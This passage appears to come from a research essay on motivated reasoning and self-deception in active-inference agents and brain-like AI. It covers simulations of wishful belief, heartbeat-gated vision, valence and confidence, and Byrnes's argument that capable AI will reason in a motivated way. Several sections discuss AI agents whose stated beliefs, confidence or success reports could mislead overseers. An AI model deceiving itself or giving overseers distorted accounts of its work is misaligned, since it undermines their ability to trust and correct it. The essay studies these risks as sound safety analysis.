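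This is entrenchment, which the cup agent avoids as long as it reads evidence correctly. But an agent that learns how to read evidence may not keep reading it correctly. In Da Costa and colleagues' scheme, the agent updates table A by crediting each observation to the states it believes it was in, and its averaged belief sets each state's share. Suppose the faulty agent, which wants the cup, is holding it half the time, and each glimpse of its hand is right two-thirds of the time. A correct agent treats every glimpse as 2:1 evidence. The faulty agent credits too many "empty" glimpses to times when it was holding the cup. If it learned table A from its own beliefs over a long period, it would come to treat an "empty" glimpse as about 1.8:1 evidence against holding the cup, and a "full" one as about 2.2:1 evidence for it. A preference that began outside table A would then have made the agent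 weigh evidence unevenly, as a motivated reasoner does.

### Whether all thinking is wishful

Some proponents of active inference welcome the connection between wanting and believing. *All thinking is ‘wishful’ thinking* (Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston, 2020) argues that motivation plays an indispensable part in forming any belief, and rejects the contrast psychologists often draw between motivation and cognition. The paper asks why people sometimes seek new information and at other times avoid it or refuse to change their minds. It matches ideas from epistemic motivation, a theory in social psychology about what people want from knowledge, to terms in active inference.

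The title *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking* makes the paper's claim sound more alarming than it is. Fisher and Hohwy (2024) explain in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* that "wishful" here covers any search for observations that the agent expects or wants, whether the agent is searching every cupboard to find out where the coffee is or wishing for doom and going to look for it. In this sense, a scientist who wants only to know the truth is a wishful thinker. The paper can therefore be right about motivation without implying that anyone's beliefs are false.

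Fisher and Hohwy expect agents to hold many false beliefs, while granting that the world limits wishful thinking. Predicting a cup of coffee will keep producing errors if there is no coffee in the house. But agents pick out observations that confirm what they already think, and the world corrects them only gradually. Someone can enjoy their coffee for years while wrongly believing that water temperature doesn't affect the taste. An agent may also avoid an informative test that takes it away from the outcomes it prefers, because less ambiguity can't always make up for more risk in the formula for G. This bias comes from which observations the agent samples, so it can affect an agent whose tables are all correct.

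*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent choosing the most informative evidence will favour evidence for what it already believes. The proof represents uncertain quantities as matrices whose order of multiplication matters, as in quantum theory. It doesn't establish this result for agents that use ordinary probability, as all the others in this section do.

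### Optimism in planning as inference

Machine-learning researchers ran into a similar problem in the 2000s and 2010s with planning as inference, a family of methods that assume the agent has succeeded and then infer which actions it probably took. The problem is that the inference can also change the agent's beliefs about luck.

Suppose a safe action always costs 1, and a gamble costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. A common version of the method counts an outcome as a success with probability e^(−cost). The safe action then succeeds 37% of the time and the gamble 51% of the time, so the agent prefers the gamble even though it costs twice as much on average. The agent also plans as if the gamble had a 98% chance of costing nothing, because that is the probability given success, when the actual chance is 50%.

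Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial explains the problem and the standard solution, which is to let inference change the probabilities of actions but not those of chance events. In the example, the agent then compares average costs and takes the gamble only 27% of the time. The result is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks both high reward and varied choices. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm published the same year, made it a standard method for controlling simulated and real robots.

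This solution lets the goal change what the agent plans to do, but not how it thinks the world works. It does for chance events what table C was meant to do for beliefs in active inference. But the solution doesn't stop an agent from overestimating how likely it is to have carried out its plan, which is the mistake in the cup example.

### Can a predictive mind deceive itself?

Self-deception requires a motive, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent made only of predictions has one. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues that explaining behaviour requires two kinds of state, one that tracks what is probable and one that tracks what is valuable. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) considers this division unnecessary and describes desire as a kind of inference about the agent's own feelings and plans.

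*Self-deception in the predictive mind* (Francesco Marchi and Albert Newen, 2022) describes four strategies by which people deceive themselves, and argues that a predictive mind could use all of them, provided the theory can explain motivation. The paper only outlines how it might. This condition matters because the older theory, with its optimistic predictions that resist revision, has no motive separate from belief, so a false belief in such an agent might just be a strong prior. In the newer theory, table C can supply the motive.

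According to Ruhr University Bochum's announcement of their paper (2022), Marchi and Newen think self-deception can protect a person's self-image and motivation in normal times but becomes dangerous in a crisis that calls for new ways of thinking. The example in the announcement is someone who keeps doubting a vaccine after it has become clear that its side effects are limited.

The cup agent comes close to self-deception in the weak sense. If its hand is empty, the 2:1 evidence supports the truth, and the agent believes the opposite because of what it prefers. But Mele also requires the agent to treat the evidence in a biased way, which it does only once its preferences have distorted table A. The agent would come close to strong self-deception if it had a record showing that it had rested, acted on that record, and still reported the averaged belief. An overseer could check for this by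 asking the agent for its belief under each plan separately, then comparing its overall answer with its belief under the plan it actually followed.

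## A simulated agent whose heartbeat gates its vision

The wish for a cup of tea influenced the agent's beliefs most when its evidence was weak, and an agent's body can affect how strong its evidence is. Allen and colleagues simulated an agent that sees clearly only between heart contractions. When it becomes aroused, its heart beats faster, so it spends less of its time seeing clearly and its visual evidence becomes less precise.

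The idea comes from physiology. When the heart contracts, pressure sensors in the large arteries send signals that dampen activity in the cortex, and a pulse of blood briefly floods the retina. Some experiments found that people sense things less well during a contraction, while others found that they sense them better, especially threatening things.

### The parts of the model

The agent has to infer two hidden facts at every step. One is whether it faces a spider or some flowers. The other is the phase of its own heart, which can be early filling, late filling or contraction. (Doctors call the filling phases diastole and the contraction systole.)

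The agent receives two observations. One is a picture of a spider or flowers, and the other is a bodily signal indicating that its heart is filling or contracting. Sensing the body is called interoception, and sensing the outside world is called exteroception.

The agent also chooses between two policies, neither of which affects whether a spider is there. Under the relaxed policy, the heart passes through both filling phases before it contracts, so a beat takes three steps. Under the aroused policy, the heart skips the late filling phase, so a beat takes two steps.

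Three numbers set how reliable everything is:

- α, the visual precision, is the chance that the picture matches the world while the heart is filling.
- β, the bodily precision, is the chance that the heart signal matches the true phase.
- ζ is the chance that the world and the heart move on as expected. At 0.9, flowers at one step are still flowers at the next 90% of the time.

A signal with a precision of 0.5 is as uninformative as a coin toss. During a contraction, the picture's precision is always 0.5, whatever α is.

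Finally, the agent prefers its heart to be contracting when it sees a spider and filling when it sees flowers, so it has a reason to become aroused if it is confident that a spider is there. But expected free energy, the score such agents use to choose policies, also penalises ambiguous observations. If α is 0.9, the entropy of the picture is 0.33 while the heart is filling and 0.69 while it contracts, so the agent gets less information if it goes straight to a contraction. Allen and colleagues expected the agent to stay relaxed and keep looking while it was unsure, and to speed up its heart only once the evidence pointed to a spider.

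### Why missing a look raises the expected threat

A simplified calculation shows how the heartbeat affects belief. Suppose α and ζ are both 0.9, the agent always knows its cardiac phase, and it has seen only flowers for a long time.

Between steps, the agent has to allow for the chance that the world has changed. If it gave a spider a probability of *p*, it now gives it 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). If the heart is filling, the agent then sees flowers, which are 9:1 evidence against a spider, and the probability falls again. If the heart is contracting, the picture has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so the probability stays where it was after the first adjustment. The agent's belief settles into a cycle:

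| Probability of a spider now | Early filling | Late filling | Contraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Aroused | 2.7% | (skipped) | 12.1% | 7.4% |

The contraction deprives the agent of the evidence of flowers that was keeping the probability of a spider low. That probability then drifts back toward 50%, where it would end up if the agent saw nothing at all. It rises without any evidence of a spider because it was close to zero, so any loss of confidence has to raise it.

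The effect would reverse in a dangerous world. If the agent had seen only spiders for a long time, its belief in a spider would fall from 98.5% in late filling to 88.8% at the contraction. The pupil study of wishful seeing linked arousal to a stronger bias toward the picture people hoped for, whereas arousal in this model makes the agent less sure of whatever it has been seeing. Experiments could test whether contractions boost fear specifically, as some researchers think, or only block evidence. In dangerous surroundings, the first should raise the expected threat and the second should lower it.

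### A spider on trial 15

In the main simulation, Allen and colleagues ran 60 subjects with random starting values and set β to 0.5 in half of them. For the first 14 trials, they showed only flowers and kept the heart in its relaxed rhythm. On trial 15 they showed a spider, and then ran 85 more trials.

In the standard agent, the expected chance of a spider on the next trial rose by about 5 percentage points at each contraction before the spider appeared. When it appeared, the expected chance jumped from about 25% to almost 65%, and the heart sped up. These figures are higher than those in the table, partly because they are for the next trial, when the world may have changed, and partly because the simulated agents had to infer the phase of their own heart.

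Allen and colleagues write that it is as if the agent "hallucinates" a threat. This seems too strong for the rise at each contraction. An agent whose probability of a threat goes from 25% to 30% still assigns flowers the higher probability, and under Bayes' rule it should be less sure when it can't see.

### Cutting off the signal from the heart

The agents with β at 0.5 received a heart signal that carried no information, which Allen and colleagues call an interoceptive lesion. These agents could still see, but they couldn't tell whether a given picture came from a moment when their vision was clear.

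After the spider appeared, the lesioned agents' hearts sped up less than those of standard agents, and their expectation of another spider rose less. A standard agent that knows its heart is filling can treat seeing a spider as 9:1 evidence that one is there. A lesioned agent has to allow for the chance that its heart is contracting. If it assumes that a third of pictures arrive during a contraction, it should treat each picture as right about 77% of the time, which makes seeing a spider only 3.3:1 evidence.

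Before the spider appeared, the lesioned agents gave it a probability 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the standard agents did. The flowers they saw while their hearts were filling reassured them less, but they also gave some weight to the flowers they saw during contractions, which a standard agent would ignore. These effects work in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious from the reasoning alone that the lesioned agents' expectation would be higher. Allen and colleagues suggest that disrupted bodily precision may be one cause of hallucinations, particularly frightening ones or ones about the body.

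The same lesion made the agent more fearful when it was safe and less responsive when a threat arrived. An overseer who measured only how strongly the agent reacted to spiders might conclude it was the calmer of the two.

In another set of simulations, Allen and colleagues varied both precisions from 0.5 to 1 and measured the agent's uncertainty. Its uncertainty about the picture depended mostly on visual precision and was lowest when both precisions were highest. Lesioning the heart signal raised visual uncertainty modestly. It also shrank the difference in uncertainty between the heart's phases, since an agent that doesn't know when its heart is contracting can't be less confident specifically then.

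### Whether the loop entrenches fear

The model could produce a vicious circle, but only a weak one. Expecting a spider leads to arousal, arousal gives the agent fewer clear pictures, and in a safe world fewer clear pictures raise the expected threat. In the simplified calculation, permanent arousal raises the average probability of a spider only from 5.1% to 7.4%, which would hardly give the agent a reason to stay aroused.

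Arousal delays the correction of a false alarm. Suppose the agent glimpses a spider during early filling and its belief that a spider is present jumps to 68%, but there are only flowers from then on. A relaxed agent gets another clear look at the next step, and its belief falls to 17%. An aroused agent's heart contracts at that step, so it gets no clear look. Its belief is still 64%, and doesn't fall to 15% until one step later.

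Fear could become entrenched only if the loop blocked nearly all the evidence, but an aroused heart still spends half its time filling, when the agent can see. Even if the agent never saw anything again, its belief that a spider was present would drift toward 50%, so it would be unsure rather than convinced. An agent that stays aroused at 50% could remain fearful for as long as it can't see, but a few clear pictures would correct its belief.

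The limited simulation results are consistent with this. In the standard agent, the cardiac response habituated, with the heart gradually slowing again over the later trials. Allen and colleagues plot the belief about spiders only up to trial 40, so the slowing of the heart is the clearest sign of recovery.

They also simulated an agent with overly precise arousal priors, meaning that before seeing anything, it already expected to be aroused. This agent started with a 75% probability of following the aroused policy, compared with 45% for the healthy agent. Over 1,000 trials, its heart beat 84 times a minute, compared with 63.5 for the healthy agent. Since each step lasts 350 milliseconds, a heart would beat about 86 times a minute if it always followed the aroused cycle and about 57 times if it always followed the relaxed one. The agent therefore seems to have been aroused almost constantly.

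Allen and colleagues report only what happened to this agent's heart, which isn't enough to call it a simulation of chronic anxiety. They don't report how likely the agent thought spiders were, or how long it took to recover from a false alarm. The model's structure implies that the agent would expect somewhat more threat in a safe world, for the reason shown in the table, but they don't measure this. A third agent, with perfect bodily precision, had a slightly slower heart than the healthy one (59.5 beats a minute). The modellers had also given it a stronger prior for being relaxed, so its slower heart may have nothing to do with its bodily precision.

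None of this is self-deception, even in the weak sense. The agent has no wish for spiders to be present, and neither policy can make one appear, so its plans can't raise its estimate that one is there in the way that planning to reach for a cup raised the estimate of holding one. Its plans can affect its beliefs only indirectly. An agent that overestimates how likely it is to be aroused will also overestimate the chance that its heart is contracting, and then discount pictures it should trust.

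### Two assumptions behind the results

Allen and colleagues built the link between heartbeat and vision into the model by hand. They describe it as "but one operational hypothesis" about how bodily rhythms might affect perception, and present the model as a proof of principle. The simulations show what would follow if heart contractions blocked vision, but they are not evidence that contractions do block it, let alone completely. Allen and colleagues suggest that their model could explain why experiments on people conflict, since the effect of a heartbeat depends on prior beliefs and on both precisions. This also makes the model hard to refute unless experimenters measure those quantities first.

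The modellers also gave the agent a correct model of its world. It knows that the picture is worthless when its heart contracts, so its doubts are justified. Suppose instead that the agent didn't know that contractions scramble the picture. After a long run of flowers, its heart contracts and it happens to get a picture of a spider, as it will in half of all contractions. It treats this noise as 9:1 evidence for a spider, and its belief rises from 11% to 53%. Conversely, if the picture stayed clear but the agent believed that contractions scrambled it, the agent would ignore good evidence whenever its heart contracted, which would happen more often when it was aroused.

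Allen and colleagues suggest that agents whose models deviate from the world could be used to study disorders in which the brain fails to regulate the body as it expects. This would also be the more useful case for designers of artificial agents, because they can't count on an agent knowing how its internal state affects its sensors.

### When bodily needs direct the senses

A bodily state can also sharpen perception where it matters. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that searches a small grid for food and water. It dies if it runs out of food, water or oxygen. Drinking puts it under water, which depletes its oxygen. The agent can only estimate these three needs from noisy signals.

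In one version, the agent gets a more reliable signal about whichever need it believes is most urgent. Total precision is fixed, so the signals about the other two needs become less reliable. In another version, the signals don't change, but thirst makes water more attractive and hunger makes food more attractive. The baseline agent has neither mechanism.

The baseline agent survived for 56% of each 120-step episode on average. Changing only its preferences gave 67%, which was not clearly better. Directing only its precision by need gave 83%, and making both changes gave 94%. The comparison between the two changes isn't quite even. Oxygen recovers by itself on land, so the agent could sharpen its sense of oxygen but had no oxygen resource to seek. Both changes improved average survival on 72 further layouts.

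The agent learned to read its bodily signals from experience. With stronger preferences, it kept its needs further from danger and so had little experience of being close to death. Its model of those states stayed vague, although its model of the states it did visit was slightly better. Because of this sampling bias, an agent that does well at meeting its needs would know least about its own signals in an emergency.

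When the agent directs precision to thirst, the thirst signal actually becomes more reliable, and the agent interprets it accordingly. Grimbly and colleagues, like Allen and colleagues, therefore assume that the agent knows how reliable its senses are. An agent that trusted its thirst signal more without the signal becoming more reliable would not gain the same benefit.

### Valence as confidence in one's own plans

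Psychologists usually describe a feeling by its arousal and its valence, which is how good or bad things seem. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence as the rate at which free energy is falling, so it is positive when an agent's observations are becoming easier to explain and negative when they are becoming harder to explain. Negative valence then raises the agent's learning rate. This tends to correct errors, because the agent learns faster from what it sees when its expectations are failing. The learners with confirmation bias, by contrast, learned least from outcomes that counted against them.

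Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, instead tied valence to how much an agent trusts its own model of what to do. Their agent also chooses plans by their expected free energy, G, but weights it by its confidence, γ:

probability of a plan ∝ e^(−γG)

The higher γ is, the more reliably the agent picks the best plan, which is the one with the lowest G. After acting, the agent uses what it observed to revise its view of which plan was right. Hesp and colleagues call the resulting signal affective charge. In outline, it is

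charge = sum over plans of (probability before − probability after) × G

If the evidence moves probability toward plans that the agent had scored well, the charge is positive and γ rises. The opposite happens if it moves probability toward badly scored plans. To a first approximation, the charge is subtracted from 1/γ.

Suppose a rat in a maze can take a shortcut with a G of 1 or check for a clue first with a G of 3. If γ is 1, the rat takes the shortcut 88% of the time. If the outcome raises its belief that the shortcut was right to 95%, the charge is about +0.14, γ rises to 1.16, and the rat now takes the shortcut 91% of the time. If the rat instead gets a shock and its belief in the shortcut drops to 30%, the charge is −1.16 and γ falls to 0.46. Even if both G values stay the same, the rat now checks for the clue 28% of the time instead of 12%.

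The agent also infers whether it is in a positive or negative valence state. This state carries over to the next trial and sets how confident the agent is before it has any new evidence. Valence thus meets the definition of an internal state variable.

Hesp and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a shock in the other and a cue that showed which was which. For the first quarter of 64 trials, the simulated rat was unsure and checked the cue. By the second quarter, it had learned where the reward usually was and took the shortcut. The researchers then switched the arms, and on trial 33 the rat took the shortcut and got an unexpected shock. It lost confidence, went back to checking the cue for the third quarter, and took the shortcut again in the fourth.

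In this task the loop corrects itself. A single bad surprise lowered the rat's confidence, which led it to collect the information it needed. Valence changes how firmly the rat commits to a plan but does not alter its rewards or evidence, whereas in Eldar and Niv's model a good mood inflates the rewards from which the agent learns. Valence can still affect the rat's perception indirectly, through any beliefs that the rat averages over its plans.

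So far the model has been simulated only as a rat in one maze, with a switch that is easy to detect. Hesp and colleagues call the simulation a demonstration of face validity and leave fitting the model to behaviour and brain data for later.

### Confidence that outlasts its reasons

Confidence of this kind can lag behind the world. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent that invests money with four partners, who may cooperate or defect. It keeps a separate confidence level for each partner and updates it after every response, using

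charge = gain × log(probability it had given to the response / 0.5)

With a gain of 1, a response that the agent thought 90% likely adds 0.59, and one that it thought 20% likely subtracts 0.92. A correct prediction can never add more than 0.69, but there is no limit to how much a surprise can subtract. The model smooths confidence from round to round, so when a reliable partner suddenly turned on the agent, the confidence built up beforehand still influenced its choices for a time.

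The charge also depends on whether the agent predicted the partner's response, not on whether the response was good for the agent. A partner who always defects is easy to predict, so the agent becomes confident there too. Across the simulations, confidence was strongly related to how predictable a partner was (correlation −0.66 with surprise) but had no clear relation to the agent's earnings (0.09). That confidence can be useful, since an agent that is sure it will be cheated can firmly decline to invest. But an overseer can't infer from high confidence that things are going well.

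Shah and Pashea designed confidence to affect how strongly the agent acts on its beliefs, not what it believes. After a betrayal, the agent may therefore begin to revise its opinion of the partner while still acting with its old conviction. Asking such an agent what it believes would not reveal how readily it will act on those beliefs.

### An agent that wrongly believes it is nearing its goal

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which misleading signals could distort both an agent's confidence and its beliefs. This agent also has to meet three needs to survive, and knows its body and surroundings only through limited signals. It adjusts its confidence in its plans according to how well they seem to be working.

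The case study adapts a test from animal research. Animals such as zebrafish will return to a place where they received a drug like cocaine, though the drug meets none of their bodily needs. Many scientists take this as a sign that the animals enjoy it. In the artificial version, the designers would give the agent signals that used to reliably precede a need being met, but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would infer a chance to meet the need, prioritize that need, and believe that it was getting closer to its preferred state. It would then keep returning to the place where it received the signals. They base this prediction on how the agent works, and the paper reports no trial of it.

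They expect the error to end eventually. The real need keeps growing while the agent collects false signals, until the evidence from its body outweighs them. Whether this happens in time depends on how precise the bodily signals are and how long the agent can survive without food. An artificial agent whose goal lies outside its own body, such as keeping a customer's data safe, has no bodily need like hunger to correct such an error.

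Solms and colleagues claim that the misled agent may plausibly feel something good as it seems to approach its goal. In their view, a state is a feeling if it is good or bad for the agent, differs in kind from the agent's other needs, and takes priority over them. They acknowledge that some of their philosophical assumptions are controversial. They also don't think that passing the test would prove much, because a system with a faulty sensor and no feelings could pass it too, so they rest their case on the mechanism.

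The false belief doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything. It also isn't self-deception, because Mele's conditions for self-deception require the evidence to favour the truth, and the agent's evidence favours the false belief, at least at first. The agent is like someone fooled by a realistic picture of a cup. Because its plan appears to be working, it would grow more confident as its mistake grew, so an overseer would have to check the need itself and not the agent's estimate of it.

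## A brain-like design in which desire directs attention

Solms and colleagues' misled agent would hold a false belief because its signals are bad. An agent can also reach a false belief by choosing which evidence to look at. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argues in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) that people do this because of how their brains learn, and that an AI system with the same design would do it too.

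### Two learning systems

Byrnes divides the brain's learning between two systems. One is a world-model, which predicts upcoming sensory input and learns from its prediction errors rather than from rewards. For example, someone who expects a ball to bounce but sees it land with a thud won't expect it to bounce next time.

The other system is an actor-critic reinforcement learner. Its critic learns from past rewards to judge whether an idea is good or bad, and its actor uses those judgements to choose what to do. The introduction to Byrnes's series on valence calls this judgement "valence", meaning how motivating a thought is, which can differ from how pleasant it is. For example, a cold person may be motivated to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb upstairs. If a thought has positive valence, it stays active, and the person tends to carry out any action it includes. If it has negative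 valence, the brain drops it and picks a partly random replacement.

Since the world-model learns only from prediction errors, wanting something to be true can't directly make a person believe it. People who want money don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash. But the reinforcement learner controls the eyes, the hands and much of attention, so it determines what the world-model learns from. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. That person can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about what they are doing. Their world-model will then learn from those stories, and they will sincerely hold the belief.

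The world-model may be right about the data it receives. Suppose one in a hundred members of some group is violent. A search for violent members returns almost only stories about violence, so a model that expects the next story to be about violence will usually be right. The mistake is to apply what is true of the search results to the whole group. To avoid it, the person would have to think about how they chose the stories, which they have a motive not to do.

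### Why nobody learns not to see lions

Scott Alexander's essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain why a brain would keep reward away from perception. Suppose you see a lion, panic and run, and your day is ruined. If your visual cortex learned from reward the way you learn to avoid places with lions, it would learn not to recognise lions, which would get you killed. Alexander concludes that the visual system must learn in some other way.

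Several readers disagreed, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One argued that a reinforcement learner compares the actions available in its actual situation. If a lion is there, seeing it and running away is better than missing it, so reward could teach a visual system to see lions. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and no later reward depends on which arrow the investor saw. Yet the investor never starts seeing red arrows as green. The reader is right that reward can train accurate vision where mistakes are harmful, but human vision seems to stay accurate even where they are harmless. Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that one visual area has its own reward for noticing anything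 scary or exciting, which would make seeing a lion rewarding there.

Turning your head is harder to classify. Suppose you glimpse a large yellowish blob at the edge of your vision. Turning to look is an action, so reward can train it, but its purpose is to find out what is there. Most people would turn, whereas people who suspect they are behind on their taxes often dread opening their budgeting program to check. Alexander speculates that reward trains only a small part of people's thinking about taxes, so they learn not to check. If it trained all of their thinking, they could convince themselves that they had paid, and no letter from the tax office would change their minds.

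### When not looking pays

Suppose looking reveals a threat 10% of the time and causes 5 units of distress when it does. An agent that looks can avoid the threat. If it doesn't look, the same threat causes 100 units of harm later. On average, looking causes 0.5 units of harm and not looking causes 10, so the agent should look. But many agents discount the future. If this one multiplies harm by 0.9 for every step of delay, the comparison depends on how far away the harm is.

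| Steps until the harm | Average cost of looking | Discounted average cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 28 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 29 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When the harm is more than 28 steps away, the agent prefers not to look. This result supports the suggestion by several of Alexander's readers that lions and taxes differ mainly in how soon the consequences arrive.

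The 10% has no effect on where the line falls, because the distress and the harm occur in the same cases. With the harm *n* steps away, the agent looks if

0.9ⁿ × 100 > 5

An agent that was 90% sure of a threat would therefore also refuse to look when the threat is 29 steps away, so making an agent more suspicious won't make it check. Making it more patient helps, because with a discount of 0.99 per step it looks at anything up to 298 steps away. Removing the distress works at any distance, since looking then has no penalty.

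One of Alexander's readers proposed another fix, which is to make "there might be a lion" scarier than "there is a lion", so that even bad news comes as a relief. In this example, a milder version would also work, in which finding no threat brings relief worth more than 0.56. The agent would then gain on average by looking, however distant the harm is.

An agent that refuses to look is ignorant but not yet wrong, because it should still put the chance of a threat at 10%. Its estimate becomes wrong later if its world-model learns from how few lions it sees without accounting for how often it looks away.

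### Avoiding thoughts

People attend to thoughts as well as sights, and Byrnes expects valence to bias both kinds of attention. To work out how to open a coconut, a person keeps the idea "and then the coconut will be open" in mind while searching for steps that could lead there. In Byrnes's model, the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts, so the appealing goal makes every step of the search more appealing and the person keeps going.

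Someone who asks how their own design might fail has to keep the thought "and then the widget will fail" in mind, which makes every step less appealing. They tend not to start, or to stop at the slightest excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations often give the job to a red team, a separate group that wants to find flaws.

Stopping early can mislead a person even if they search honestly. Suppose a designer starts with an even chance that their design has a serious flaw, and each minute of searching has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. After 30 minutes without finding one, the designer can put the chance of a flaw at 4%. If they give up after three minutes, they should still put it at 42%. But if they remember only that they looked and found nothing, they may feel as safe as if they had searched for half an hour.

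The same mechanism protects beliefs. People learn that taking a good counterargument seriously can lead to doubt. If someone would hate to doubt a belief, the idea of reading a good counterargument to it is unappealing from the start, even if they wish they were more open-minded.

People don't always avoid opposing arguments, though. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) describes a study in which the people with the strongest political beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments against their own side, mostly finding fault with them. Byrnes's model can explain this, because "and then this argument will be wrong" is an appealing goal for a search. So an overseer can't judge how open-minded a system is by how long it spends on contrary evidence.

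A false belief that a person keeps by avoiding evidence is self-deception in the weak sense. Someone who avoids unwelcome evidence thoroughly enough ends up with data that support the false belief, so the case may not meet Mele's four conditions. But those conditions are sufficient but not necessary for self-deception.

Strong self-deception requires the accurate information too, and avoidance may sometimes require it. Alexander describes walking through a friend's kitchen while on a diet. He wanted to know whether there were brownies on the counter but was afraid of being tempted, so he glanced at the edge of the counter and avoided the part where they were most likely to be. He could do that only because he had a good idea of where they would be.

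### Why worry persists

Anxious rumination seems to break the rule that the brain drops thoughts with negative valence. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Each thought is upsetting, and the parent surely doesn't want any of them to be true.

Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample and attributes it to involuntary attention, which valence does not control. When your arm itches badly, you can hardly think about anything else. Even if your brain rejects one thought about the itch, the next will be about the itch too. Anxiety constrains the parent's thoughts in the same way. In April 2026, Byrnes refined the explanation by comparing anxiety to the reflex that turns people toward a sudden noise. The feeling of anxiety repeatedly pulls attention back to itself, perhaps several times a second when it is intense, and each pull brings a burst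 of negative valence.

Worry therefore works against avoidance by making people think about how things could go wrong. Byrnes believes some people benefit from it in this way, but he doesn't recommend it. Worry also has its own sampling bias, since the parent never gets around to imagining that the child missed the bus. A designer who copied the brain's reinforcement learner but left out involuntary attention would get the avoidance without the worry that counteracts it.

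### Valence as something the agent senses

Byrnes thinks valence also affects beliefs as an input to the world-model, much like hunger or the sense of balance. When the brain groups similar things into a concept, similar valence counts as one of the similarities.

Some words are partly defined by whether people like the thing described. This causes no trouble with words such as "pest" or "roadblock", because everyone understands that they express dislike, but with other words it distorts what people think they are describing. For example, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology will tend to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Two people can also use the same word for different concepts without noticing. If an AI system's concept of a "successful" task were partly defined by what the system found rewarding, its overseers could misread an honest report of success.

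This route may also produce the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences more specific judgements about it. In a 2000 study, Finucane and colleagues found that people tended to rate technologies as either risky with little benefit or safe and beneficial, especially under time pressure. Reading that a technology had large benefits also tended to lower people's estimates of its risks. Byrnes accepts the findings but suggests that some participants took a question about benefits to mean "is this technology good overall?" If so, part of the effect comes from how people understood the question rather than what they believed about the risks.

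Using valence as evidence can be reasonable, because good qualities often go together. A company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres. The danger is counting the same evidence twice, as can happen when a creak causes fear. Someone who dislikes Amazon because they read that it had broken antitrust law shouldn't treat the dislike as further evidence that it did. People can make this mistake without wanting Amazon to be guilty, so it isn't self-deception even in the weak sense.

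### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes doubts that designers can build a highly capable AI whose desires have no effect on its beliefs, and he considers his argument "pretty watertight". He expects at least some motivated reasoning in any AI that can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, for example by picking out the information most worth learning. He finds it hard to believe that an AI without this ability, such as GPT-4, will ever do innovative science at a human level.

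An AI that directs its own thinking will avoid unwelcome thoughts only if learning bad news is itself bad for it, which in principle it need not be. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 and the agent can do nothing about it, so the agent expects to lose 10. If it looks, it will expect to lose 100 in one case out of ten and nothing in the other nine. The average is still 10, so a critic that scored looking by its average result would give the agent no reason to avoid it. If the agent could act on what it learned, the same critic would score looking higher than not looking.

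In Byrnes's model, the bias arises because the critic scores each thought while it is active. It scores "the widget will fail" as bad whether the person is planning to build the widget or looking for flaws in it. A reader of his post suggested that an AI could adjust its critic to the context, so that imagining a failure would count as progress during a search for flaws. Byrnes doubted that programmers could separate the two activities so cleanly, since people often plan and look for flaws at the same time. He thought learned habits would handle the mixture better, though he wasn't confident. Some motivated reasoning therefore seems likely in a brain-like AI, but the argument doesn't show how much.

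The claim about innovative science needs revisiting, because AI systems had done a good deal of it by 2026. *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes how an AI company's internal model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are a fixed distance apart, and mathematicians thought he had found essentially the best arrangement. The model found a better one by working in the opposite direction from what people expected. Some have suggested that human mathematicians had looked the wrong way because of Erdős's authority. AI systems have since solved other famous open problems.

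These results would refute Byrnes only if they came from systems that could not direct their own thinking. Current reasoning models can probably direct theirs to some extent, since they choose which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them. If so, Byrnes would expect them to show some motivated reasoning.

Byrnes has also pointed out that AI work in mathematics relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas human mathematicians made progress long before such programs existed. A system that depends on a checker may waste time on an approach it favours, but the checker keeps it from accepting a faulty proof. This suggests a partial way out of the dilemma, in which desire could direct the search while something with no stake in the outcome judges the result. This helps less when an overseer wants to know whether a plan is safe, because no program can check that the way Lean checks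 a proof.

### Did self-deception evolve to persuade others?

Byrnes regards motivated reasoning as a by-product of a good way to learn. Trivers's rival theory is that people deceive themselves because it makes them harder to catch when they deceive others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that self-deceivers save the mental effort of lying, and that other people may punish them less if the deception comes out. To explain how one mind can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers point to separations within it, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memories.

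*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This fits the theory that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, but doesn't show that it did. People might also become overconfident because others overrate them.

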